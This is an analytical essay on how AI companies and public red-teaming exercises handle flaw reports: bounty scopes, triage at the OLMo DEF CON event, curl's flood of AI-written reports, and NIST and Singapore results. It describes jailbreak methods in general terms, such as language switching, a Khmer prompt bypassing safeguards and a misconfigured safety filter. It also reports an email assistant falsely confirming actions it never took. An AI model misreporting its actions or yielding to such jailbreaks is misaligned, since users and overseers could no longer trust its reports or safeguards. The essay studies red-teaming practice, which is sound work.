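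In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system that screens for dangerous weapons information. The company restricted the programme to invited testers so that it could give them timely feedback. According to the forum essay, the current version pays up to $35,000 and requires a non-disclosure agreement.

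A narrow target makes success easy to judge and limits the sponsor's costs. A universal jailbreak is also especially dangerous because it could help an attacker through many stages of a project. But someone who needs only one dangerous answer could benefit from a prompt that reliably gets answers to three of OpenAI's five questions, and the person who finds that prompt isn't guaranteed a reward.

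The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covers prompts, responses and communications. Secrecy about the prompts and responses is easy to justify, since they could help someone build a weapon. It is harder to justify for communications, which would include any argument about whether a jailbreak had met the rules. OpenAI could keep the dangerous material secret and still let participants disclose how many people took part, how many succeeded and whether the company fixed what they found. Under the present terms, outsiders depend on the company for that information. Companies sometimes provide such information. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions.

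### Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025, bases rewards on what an attack achieves. A tester can earn up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a major product such as Search, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google also pays for attacks that leak sensitive data or steal a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The program excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, and asks testers to report them through each product's feedback function. Google's 2023 rules also excluded jailbreaks and false answers.

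Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but gives a separate email address for safety problems.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000 for security flaws in the company's AI assistant. Testers can report harmful content on the same website by selecting "AI derived harm", but these reports don't normally earn a reward. Microsoft also excludes cases in which the model only appears to have run code, which closely resemble the email assistant's false confirmations. It directs anyone who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, whose public programmes exclude jailbreaks. A tester who finds a jailbreak in an OpenAI model through Copilot may therefore have no claim to a reward from either company.

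| Sponsor | Pays for | Excludes from public bounties | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, harm by agents, company leaks, ways around account controls; biology jailbreaks in private | Jailbreaks, with possible case-by-case exceptions | Details of security flaws during repair; everything in the biology bounty |
| Google | Attacks that change accounts, leak data or steal models | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, hallucinations | None stated in the AI programme's announcement |
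| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code; universal jailbreaks in private | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Even the existence of a vulnerability, until Anthropic confirms in writing; private bounty under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Microsoft | Copilot security flaws of at least moderate severity | Harmful content, leaks of the assistant's hidden instructions, prompt injections that affect only the attacker | Coordinated disclosure, in which testers give the company time to repair a flaw before they publish |

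A finding outside a bounty's scope may be easier to publish than one inside it. Anthropic restricts the publication of vulnerabilities, but its policy leaves unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one. The forum essay notes that many people already post jailbreaks on social media for fun, so excluding jailbreaks from a bounty doesn't necessarily keep them from the public. A cautious tester may still keep quiet, because it is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise not to sue people who follow its policy covers jailbreaks.

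### Do the reasons justify the exclusions?

The companies mainly argue that a bounty suits flaws with a definite fix. In 2023, OpenAI said that model safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs". An engineer can correct a faulty permission check in one place, whereas stopping a jailbreak may require changing how the model responds to thousands of prompts. Kotsovinos and Flynn make a related case for Google's feedback function, which records the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

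This is a good reason not to promise a quick repair, but a weaker reason not to pay. The private biology bounties show that companies are willing to pay for jailbreaks. A feedback function probably works well for reporting a single bad response, but the email tester's evidence is a failure rate across sixty conversations. Someone who did that much work would want a reviewer to read the whole report.

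The number of possible jailbreaks is a more practical problem. A tester who finds one that works can reword it hundreds of times, and a sponsor that paid for each version would soon run out of money. Anthropic's public bounty avoids this for ordinary software by paying once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, but it is much harder to tell whether two prompts exploit the same weakness in a language model. A sponsor can instead cap the total it pays, so the number of jailbreaks doesn't justify excluding them completely. OpenAI reserves its main biology prize for the first winner, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

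The risk of exposing dangerous details is a reason for private handling and careful vetting, and that risk is far greater for some jailbreaks than for others. It doesn't explain why a company would exclude hallucinations or unequal treatment of different groups from its bug bounty.

Critics can reasonably object that the excluded flaws may harm users most. Microsoft lists encouragement of self-harm, election falsehoods and unfair treatment among its content problems. Reviewers decide whether to investigate each report of these problems but don't rate its severity. Under the Copilot rules, a poorly written report of a moderate flaw that lets an attacker run code in a user's browser earns $250. A careful report that the assistant encourages suicide would normally earn nothing, even though that problem could be much more dangerous and doesn't require an attacker.

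A company can learn about such behaviour in other ways, including its own tests and complaints from users. Bounties for bad answers would also attract many trivial reports, which would take reviewers' time away from serious ones. A sponsor could reduce that problem by paying only for reports of a few severe harms and requiring repeated trials. The forum essay suggests starting with cases where a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A broad exclusion is defensible if the alternative channel works, but outsiders have little way to check whether it does.

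It is also hard to tell whether sponsors exclude flaws selectively. Nearly every bounty report is bad news for the sponsor, so the useful comparison is between flaws that are cheap to fix and those that are expensive or embarrassing. Google and OpenAI have excluded jailbreaks since 2023, so they probably did not write the rule to bury a recent finding. However, a sponsor could narrow its scope after receiving reports of expensive or embarrassing flaws. Microsoft publishes a revision history that outsiders can check for such changes. It added moderate flaws to the Copilot programme in February 2025, then removed a category called "model manipulation" that September, citing consistency with its severity classification. Judging whether earlier reports influenced that decision would require seeing those reports.

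### What happens to redirected reports

None of the four companies appears to publish how many reports its alternative channels receive, how many get an answer or how many lead to a change. Google reported paying over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, but its review of that year gives no figures for in-product feedback. Microsoft says content reports help shape its standards and products but gives no numbers.

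Companies and researchers track known security vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers, which are numbers in a shared public catalogue. Under its assignment rules, OpenAI does not give these identifiers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). Outsiders can therefore look up some of OpenAI's security flaws but have no similar list of safety findings.

Individual complaints are limited evidence of how companies handle reports. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's allegation that Anthropic does not answer emails from people who point out its errors. That July, the researcher and collaborators from a computer security team at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around its chatbots' protections, and the article reported that a jailbreak still worked. If accurate, the account shows one failure, but not how often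 Anthropic ignores such emails or whether it responds faster to messages it welcomes. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but its policy does not make clear whether this includes emails about jailbreaks.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter tried a wider scope in 2021. Its software cropped photos around the part it predicted people would look at first, and users had complained that it favoured white faces over Black ones. The company's machine-learning ethics team confirmed that the software treated groups unequally and published its study in May. Kyra Yee, who worked on the study, said in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision* (2021) that the study had oversimplified race and might have missed other problems. She wanted a formal way for outsiders to raise concerns the team had not considered.

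Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) gave participants the cropping code and a week to look for harms of any kind. Outside judges helped review the entries, and prizes totalled $7,000 (Tech Brew, 2021). Participants found that the software also marginalised elderly people, disabled people and Arabic text, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). The results support Yee's view that a company's choice of questions can hide problems, even when its staff look for them in good faith.

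Twitter presented the unwelcome results publicly at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised this openness but noted that the results were unlikely to provoke a full congressional investigation. Openness was also easier for Twitter because the company had begun to show more photos uncropped in May, before the contest. Few companies would find it as easy to publish flaws in a product they were about to launch.

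Twitter described the contest as a one-off and left the scope of its security bounty unchanged. It would close a bias report sent to the security bounty by mistake and not count it as a contest entry, whereas OpenAI can move misdirected reports between its programmes. In a later post that Predictive Analytics World republished, Twitter said it hoped bias bounties could become an important tool for companies. It laid off most of the ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company.

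## How submitted reports are accepted or rejected

Reviewers usually check that a report within a bounty's scope is complete, new and reproducible before they decide whether the flaw matters, how severe it is and what to pay. The initial checks leave fairly little room for opinion, while the later decisions depend much more on what the reviewers consider important.

### From completeness to payment

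The curl project's reviewers explain their decisions in public, so their triage is unusually easy to follow. *curl bug-bounty stats*, by curl's founder and lead developer Daniel Stenberg, lists seven long-time maintainers on the security team, who handle everything from the first reading to the severity rating. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a team member confirms that a human has seen the report, and the team explains any rejection.

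A complete report saves reviewers from repeating the tester's work. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg asks for a short explanation in the reporter's own words, a script that triggers the flaw, the affected versions and, if possible, a fix. The tester who caught the email assistant giving false confirmations could supply everything except the fix, since she can't change the model.

Reviewers then look for duplicates, which are harder to recognise in a language model than in ordinary software. If one person reports that an assistant falsely claimed to have archived a message, and another reports that it falsely claimed to have deleted one, a reviewer could reasonably treat the second report as the same flaw or as a new one.

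A finding is also harder to reproduce when the system behaves differently from run to run. At the email assistant's failure rate of 23%, a reviewer who tries the request three times has about a 45% chance of seeing no failure, and could close the report in good faith as impossible to reproduce. Ten tries would reduce that chance to 7%.

Reviewers judge significance by comparing the behaviour with what the product is supposed to do. Stenberg tells people who submit reports that a problem described in the documentation probably isn't a vulnerability. That advice is sensible for a programming tool whose users read the manual. It would be a poor reason to dismiss the email finding, because the company could add "confirmations may be inaccurate" to a help page that few users will see.

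Severity causes more arguments. According to Stenberg, researchers normally rate a flaw several degrees worse than curl's team does, and the team sometimes sets the rating against the researcher's will. Researchers gain money or prestige from a high rating, so these disagreements aren't good evidence that the team is biased.

Payment is the last step, and a company that both judges reports and pays for them saves money by rejecting them. The reviewers at curl did not, because an outside project called the Internet Bug Bounty funded the rewards until curl stopped paying them.

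Sponsors can hand some of this work to a commercial platform. The security company Sophos uses one partly because of disagreements over reproducibility, severity and scope, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. Platform staff may be less defensive about a product than the engineers who built it, but the sponsor is still their customer. Software now does some of the sorting too. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes stricter vetting, AI-powered filters and a new HackerOne tool that helps customers validate AI-generated findings. Some sponsors, including OpenAI, use a platform but decide themselves whether to accept a report.

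### The OLMo bounty

The best-documented AI case took place at DEF CON in August 2024, where hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the reviewers' side. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, and the reviewers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

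Testers had to find behaviour that contradicted OLMo's model card, a document describing a model's purpose and test results. They earned a bounty if their report showed that the card needed to change. The organisers made this easier by writing a card with few details and deliberately unachievable claims.

The reviewers came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. They worked on OLMo's safety programme, so they were in effect judging complaints about their own work. Dreadnode, a security startup, supplied the software for testing the model, and Bugcrowd supplied the system in which reviewers and testers discussed each report. Volunteers helped testers argue their case. According to *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a guide from the event's host, AI Village, testers could also appeal to the organisers, so the sponsor's initial decision wasn't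 necessarily final.

McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. With 200 reports to judge, the panel did quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. Usually the tester had shown another example of a known type of failure, but the panel wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. Testers could revise and resubmit these reports.

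The misunderstanding was natural because, at the previous year's contest, AI Village had asked people for single examples of a model behaving badly. Many of the hackers were also used to ordinary software, where one working attack proves that a vulnerability exists. But one bad response from a language model may only reflect a failure rate that the developer has already published.

### A higher bar for contradicting the sponsor

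AI Village's *Rubric* told reviewers to grade a report's significance, evidence, and consistency with published evaluations. A report that contradicted an existing evaluation had to meet a higher standard of proof than one about something nobody had tested.

A small sample can make a model look less safe than it is. Suppose the model card says that OLMo refuses 90% of malicious requests, and a tester gets harmful answers to 5 of 20, a refusal rate of 75%. A model that really refuses 90% would do at least that badly in about 4% of such samples. A tester who tried ten separate sets of 20 prompts would therefore have a 36% chance of finding at least one result that bad, and could report it without mentioning the rest. The event's software recorded every prompt and response, so reviewers could check for unreported results.

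However, the rule also protects a sponsor whose tests were poor. A developer that has published a flattering but badly designed benchmark can demand more evidence from someone who disputes it than from someone who raises an unrelated problem. The team behind the rubric said it would welcome proof that its evaluations were terrible, and at least one tester did get it to publish a much less flattering figure.

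### The tester who earned $2,350

That tester was Dustin Farley, who was fairly new to AI. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he writes that he overslept on the first morning, missed the opening announcements and started trying prompts that the model should refuse. When the panel replied to an early report by asking which part of the model card was wrong and by how much, he had to go to the reviewers' table to ask what a model card was.

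During that first day, the panel began offering $50 for a single prompt that broke the model card's claims and $500 for evidence strong enough to change the card. By evening, Farley had submitted six reports and earned $50 each for four of them. The panel then announced that jailbreaks would no longer qualify for $50, although a systematic jailbreak could still earn $500.

Farley found the change frustrating, according to McGregor and colleagues, but he adapted by running 20 prompts 25 times each and submitting the results. The panel asked for more data, and he won his first $500 award after two rounds of revision. For later reports, he learned to use a programming tool that could test a hundred or more prompts. He finished with two $500 awards, seven $50 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work.

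One participant's successful jailbreak report led to a warning in the model card that small changes to a prompt could cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%. Another of his reports failed because he had left out the statistics and the event ended before he could add them. The panel had no reason to doubt that flaw more than the others, so a deadline alone can exclude a finding that might have been valid.

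Farley benefited from talking to the reviewers in person, one of whom happened to walk past on the first evening when he needed help. McGregor and colleagues believe the event would not have succeeded without such conversations. A tester who submits the same early draft to an ordinary online bounty may get a standard reply and give up.

### The winning report on legal advice

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, won the prize for best single submission. His first bounty was for a jailbreak that switched between languages. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he explains that he then stopped attacking the model and looked for weaknesses in the model card. The card did not rule out legal advice, so he asked OLMo about laws that didn't exist, and it described them as if they were real.

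One tester submitted a report with eight prompts. A reviewer told him the report was close to earning the higher reward but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote 12 more. The panel accepted the report and added a warning about professional advice to the model card. It could have rejected the report, because the Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in a different document that the testers had not seen.

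The warning made the documentation more accurate but did not stop the model from inventing laws. McGregor and colleagues think it greatly reduces the chance of harm among responsible users. That seems optimistic for people who use a product built on the model and never see the warning. The warning also makes similar reports easier to reject in future, since the behaviour no longer contradicts the documentation. The panel advises developers to prohibit any use for which they can't judge flaw reports. This is prudent if the model also refuses such requests, as the panel recommends, but a developer that changed only the documentation would mostly be protecting itself from complaints.

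### Why single jailbreaks lost their reward

The panel mostly cited rigour to explain the rule change after the first day. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 attempts on average to find a failure. One failure is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. Too much work or a dislike of jailbreak reports could also explain the change.

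This argument justifies asking for more evidence before paying $500, but it doesn't explain why only jailbreaks lost the $50 reward. A single bad response of any other kind is equally weak evidence, yet it still qualified. Workload explains the difference better. After the panel rejudged all the reports under the new rules, it paid more than 20 bounties, most of them for jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues say the smaller reward had "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that testers could mass-produce.

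The panel also favored some kinds of reports, and AI Village had told participants which ones before the event. It said it was not interested in a small collection of jailbreaks and suggested hazardous uses or overlooked groups of people instead.

Still, the panel had a possible reason to want fewer jailbreak reports. The jailbreaks got past WildGuard, the Allen Institute's own safety filter, and the reviewers discovered during the event that they had connected it to OLMo more permissively than they had realized. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, but OLMo could still answer the request. A guaranteed refusal would have been safer. But the panel kept paying for systematic jailbreaks, put Farley's results in the model card and described the faulty setup in its paper, so it probably wasn't trying to hide bad news.

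Workload therefore seems the most likely reason for the timing of the change and for singling out jailbreaks. However, the main accounts come from the panel and two prizewinners, and someone who left after losing the $50 reward might describe the decision less favorably.

Acceptance rates for each type of flaw would provide a better test, but McGregor and colleagues do not report them. The $7,400 in payments could have covered at most 14 of the larger awards, equal to 7% of the 200 reports. A public repository contains the panel's standard replies and its versions of the model card. To calculate acceptance rates from such a repository, a researcher would need each report's category and final verdict, and a way to connect each resubmission to its original.

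### More reports than people can read

OLMo's reviewers had to handle 200 reports in a weekend. Other reviewers face a continuous stream, and AI has made reports much easier to write. From 2019, curl's bug bounty uncovered 87 vulnerabilities and paid researchers more than $100,000. In earlier years, over 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. By July 2025, only about 5% did, and Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of submissions were AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written reports.

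Curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. In *The pressure*, Stenberg hoped that removing the money would remove the incentive to invent flaws. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found that other open-source maintainers had also closed their bounties, and some were banning people who submitted bad AI-generated reports.

By spring 2026, the share of curl's reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15–16%, and the slop had almost disappeared. But the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. The improvement is hard to attribute to the end of the bounty, because AI tools were getting much better at finding flaws during the same months. Money also can't fully explain the earlier rise in reports, because HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and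 Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose.

Many of the vulnerability reports that curl now rejects still describe real problems. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports identified what the team calls "just a bug", a fault with no meaningful effect on security. More than half of all reports found something wrong, but a count of confirmed vulnerabilities would include only about one report in six.

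Submissions across HackerOne rose 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share that identified real vulnerabilities stayed at about 25%, according to AI Directory's *AI generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*, which cites the Financial Times. For every 100 reports the platform received before, it now receives 176. About 44 of these are valid, up from about 25, and reviewers must reject the other 132 or so, up from about 75.

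Some projects have responded by temporarily pausing submissions. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Nextcloud, which also makes open-source software, paused its programme until it could screen reports better. These pauses delay good and bad findings alike, so they aren't selective in the sense used here, but they can still leave a serious flaw unrepaired for an extra month.

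Reviewers short of time may also start to favour reports that are easy to understand. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system like Bugcrowd's, which filters reports by the submitter's past success. They had reason to, since some OLMo testers made claims that their own data contradicted. But Zheng and colleagues' matched pairs suggest that reputation may already affect how reviewers treat similar reports, and filtering by it would further disadvantage newcomers. Both OLMo grand prizes went to people who learned what the panel wanted only after they began submitting.

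### Crowding and unfamiliar ideas

The best large-scale evidence on overload comes from organisations' suggestion boxes. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) used data from a leading provider of crowdsourcing software to study how 922 organisations, from city governments to companies in 14 industries, responded to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. They used text and network analysis to measure how distant each suggestion was from the organisation in content, structure and personal connection.

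Each of the three kinds of distance independently made an organisation less likely to pay attention to a suggestion, and the effect grew with the number of suggestions received. Organisations that had asked outsiders for new ideas therefore became more inclined to notice familiar ones.

Piezunka, in *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, compares handling many suggestions to returning from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easiest emails first. Many organisations also feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, so staff have a reason to choose those that need little work. Greve (2015), in *Online Suggestion Boxes*, concludes that an organisation with many suggestions will use an idea far from what it already knows only if the idea is exceptional.

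A suggestion for a new product differs from a report that an existing one is dangerous, and a security team may have a duty to read every report. The study also measured how distant an idea was, not whether it was unwelcome. Even so, the email finding could be overlooked because it involves no attacker and fits none of the usual security categories. A tired reviewer might put it aside for a report of a stolen password, which takes five minutes to confirm. If unfamiliar flaws also tend to be expensive to fix, overload would remove more of the unwelcome findings even when nobody wanted to suppress them.

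OLMo's panel partly avoided this problem by rewarding novelty. Its rubric encouraged reports about behaviour that no published evaluation covered, and the panel gave its prize for best submission to a report about law, a field far from most hackers' experience. It could do so because it had legal experts available. But on the second day, the panel narrowed what it accepted by requiring all submissions to be in English, because reviewers had struggled to grade samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Shea-Blymyer had earned his first bounty with that kind of report. The rule saved time, but anyone who found that the model was more dangerous in Korean could no longer submit the evidence.

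### Disputes over intended behaviour

A vendor can accept every fact in a report and still close it because it says the product works as intended or someone else is responsible. Stenberg gives his own account of three such disputes from 2026, one in which he reported the problem and two in which he was a reviewer. They concern flaws in ordinary software, so they can't show how often AI developers reject findings this way, but an AI developer could easily give the same reasons.

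Early in the year, Stenberg told Microsoft that its package service, nuget, was distributing badly outdated copies of curl that users had uploaded. One contained 64 known vulnerabilities and was still downloaded almost 1,000 times a week. Microsoft closed the report within 48 hours as "not a vulnerability", replying that it did not own the packages and that he should contact the owners. Stenberg objected that owners who cared would have updated their packages years ago, and that Microsoft was helping to spread insecure software by hosting the packages.

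Stenberg's and Microsoft's positions are both reasonable. Curl's licence allows people to share old versions, and Stenberg admits he has no definite solution. Microsoft's answer also commits it to less work, since accepting responsibility for seven packages could mean accepting it for every neglected package on the service. Microsoft did not fix the problem, even after one of its developers pressed the case internally. It had closed an almost identical report three years earlier, and nothing happened until Stenberg complained on Twitter. The packages from that report have since disappeared, but others just as outdated have taken their place.

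In May 2026, the curl project received a report from someone who had scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's team agreed with one, which it rated as low severity and planned to fix in its June release. It dismissed three because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings, and classed the last as an ordinary bug. The project later published the full report, so outsiders can judge those decisions.

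A larger disagreement came in November, when Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found one completely wrong. The team therefore agreed that 41 of the 45 described a real problem, and it had dealt with all but eleven of the reported bugs when he wrote.

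Curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of those 36 might have counted a year earlier. Stenberg argues that AI tools find strange combinations of settings that nobody would use, and that publishing an alert for each one creates work without protecting anyone. He also admits that the maintainers are overloaded and that he takes criticism of curl personally. His reasons may be sound, but they show that a sponsor can raise its threshold because of the number of reports, even if the flaws are just as serious, so a falling acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that testers are doing worse work.

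Stenberg can't raise the threshold as far as he might like. The curl team considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the public system that assigns CVE identifiers has an appeals process, and someone else could issue an identifier that curl had refused. Appeals probably wouldn't help a tester who reports a jailbreak or a hallucination, since OpenAI, for one, doesn't assign CVE identifiers to such flaws.

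Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public from the start. Anyone can read the discussion and ask the team to reconsider its verdict. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, so curl still keeps reports of serious ones private. Curl considers openness about rejected reports a basic requirement. When it moved back to HackerOne in March, one of its complaints about GitHub's reporting tool was that the tool could not publish invalid reports. An AI developer could likewise publish a general description of each rejected report, without any dangerous prompts, and the reason for rejecting it.

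## What public red-teaming exercises publish and withhold

When a public red-teaming exercise ends, its organisers hold hundreds or thousands of transcripts that few other people have seen. They and the sponsor then decide who gets the data first, whether to name the systems, how much to combine the results and when to release a report. A finding that passed triage can still be left out at this stage.

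The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran three red-teaming exercises in late 2024. Singapore's government published a detailed report on the first about two months after its last session. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a year to publish anonymised results from the second. The report on the third, held at a security conference, was never published. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes all three exercises and recommends the approach to other governments. Several people who helped design or run the exercises co-wrote the paper, so they had reason to present them favourably.

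### Anonymous results from the ARIA pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme studies what happens when people use AI applications in realistic settings. Any adult living in the United States could join the online red-teaming part of its pilot, and 457 people enrolled. In September and October 2024, they tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

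These scenarios stood in for more serious risks. In *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain that a plot twist represents private or dangerous information that an assistant should protect. If the guide reveals how a series ends, NIST learns about leaks without exposing anyone's personal data. The transcripts therefore probably contain little that would be dangerous to publish.

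NIST tests only systems that their owners submit, so it had to make the pilot attractive to companies. NIST (2024) told them in a list of common questions that they could stay anonymous and still see how they compared with the other entrants. It also promised the public access to "the specific results of all technologies" it evaluated. The evaluation plan promised all the data to the teams that submitted applications. Schwartz and colleagues added that ARIA was "not for reporting, oversight or certification purposes". The teams best placed to fix a flaw would therefore get all the data, while regulators and customers would get whatever NIST published.

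Anonymity probably brings in companies that would otherwise not take part. But a hospital or school choosing between two of the tested products can't use an anonymous result to avoid the worse one, and its seller faces no customer pressure to improve it.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), NIST's November 2025 report on the pilot, states that five organisations submitted seven applications. Its appendices (NIST, 2025) give statistics for 508 conversations that NIST's annotators examined. In one set of judgements, which NIST calls calibrated, annotators decided that an application had broken its rules in 49 of 267 cases (18%). In a larger uncalibrated set of 964, they found a breach in 185 cases and none in 445, and reached no verdict on the other 334.

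These totals combine the applications, so they don't show whether one product accounted for most of the violations. NIST also counts a violation when an application withholds something it should have shared. A guide that gives away an ending and a guide that refuses to name the lead actor would each add one to the total.

The appendices also contain example scores for three applications, which NIST calls A, B and C. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

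| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three scores above it, so good results can't hide a bad one. A simple average would have given the meal planner about 4.2 instead of 6.3. NIST warns readers not to compare the columns, because each application did a different task. The warning is sound, but it means the public can't rank the three overall scores, and it can't match them to products either.

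The pilot also collected information that most bug bounties lack. A questionnaire asked each red-teamer how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, which would be enough to calculate a success rate. In the appendices, NIST converts the answers about successful attacks into scores of 1.98, 3.13 and 1.89 out of 10 without giving the counts. Another question asked whether the application had produced harm outside the assigned scenario, which could reveal flaws that the scope had missed, but NIST leaves those answers out of the scores.

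The original conversations would let outsiders check the annotators' work. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) includes a plan to release them after each round of testing, once NIST had removed identifying details. In June 2026, the list of documents on NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page included no conversations. This is weak evidence that NIST decided against releasing them, because the list also omitted the pilot report, which NIST had published elsewhere, so the page may have been out of date.

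### Singapore's named models and published counts

In January 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA, 2025) told the public to expect detailed findings in February, and it published them on time. Because it had announced a date, IMDA could not easily have stayed silent.

The Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge tested whether language models repeat cultural stereotypes in everyday use. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) names the four models tested: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which the national programme AI Singapore developed. The testers saw only code names, so a company's reputation could not influence them.

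IMDA published how many responses testers flagged and how many of those annotators accepted. In person, testers flagged 2,209 responses and annotators accepted 1,335. Online, testers flagged 3,104 and annotators accepted 1,887. Annotators rejected, or could not agree on, about 39% of the flagged responses overall. Outsiders can't calculate this figure for most bug bounties.

IMDA's "success rate" is the share of flagged responses that annotators accepted, so it measures how often annotators agreed with testers, not how often the models failed. At one point IMDA describes 55.6% as the share of all prompts that led to a biased answer about race, religion or ethnicity, but the table behind that figure shows 115 accepted responses out of 207 that testers had flagged. If a tester sent ten prompts, flagged two of the answers and had one accepted, the rate by IMDA's method would be 50%, although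 only one prompt in ten had worked.

The same problem affects IMDA's comparison between languages. Annotators accepted 67% of flagged responses in the regional languages and 49% in English. IMDA suggests that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' language skills and the quality of their prompts could have affected the result. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English responses, while each country's own annotator graded those in its language, so stricter grading in English could also explain part of the gap. Having the country annotators blindly regrade some English responses would have tested this.

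The scoring rules also shaped the results. IMDA found that 86% of the successful attempts needed only one prompt. But a tester earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point for taking three, because IMDA wanted short examples it could turn into automated tests. The figure shows that a single ordinary question can draw out a stereotype, but it is weak evidence of what longer conversations would produce.

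IMDA names the models, but its quantitative findings break down the successful attempts by language and type of bias, not by model. They show that gender stereotypes made up 26% of successful attempts, but not whether Claude or Llama produced more. A simple ranking would have been unfair because each country tested only three of the four models and some models did not support every language. IMDA could still have published the counts with that warning, as NIST did with its scores.

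IMDA also had its own interests in the results. It describes itself as an economic developer as well as a regulator, and its partner in the exercise, AI Singapore, developed SEA-LION, one of the models tested. Combining the results would have protected SEA-LION if it had done badly. Nothing in the report suggests that it did, or that IMDA combined the figures to protect it, but readers can't check either possibility.

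In 2026, IMDA avoided naming companies by testing simulated applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from these applications. In one case, a tester needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked at once. IMDA's staff told GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that look strong in English can fail unnoticed in other languages. A sponsor can publish such a finding freely because it embarrasses no company. Developers can use it to decide what to test, but it gives customers no information about the products they use.

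### The CAMLIS report that never came out

The third exercise grew out of the ARIA pilot. Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers from the online phase to a red-teaming event at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS), held in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26 October 2024. One of them described the invitation in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, and was struck that someone with a humanities PhD could now break a company's model.

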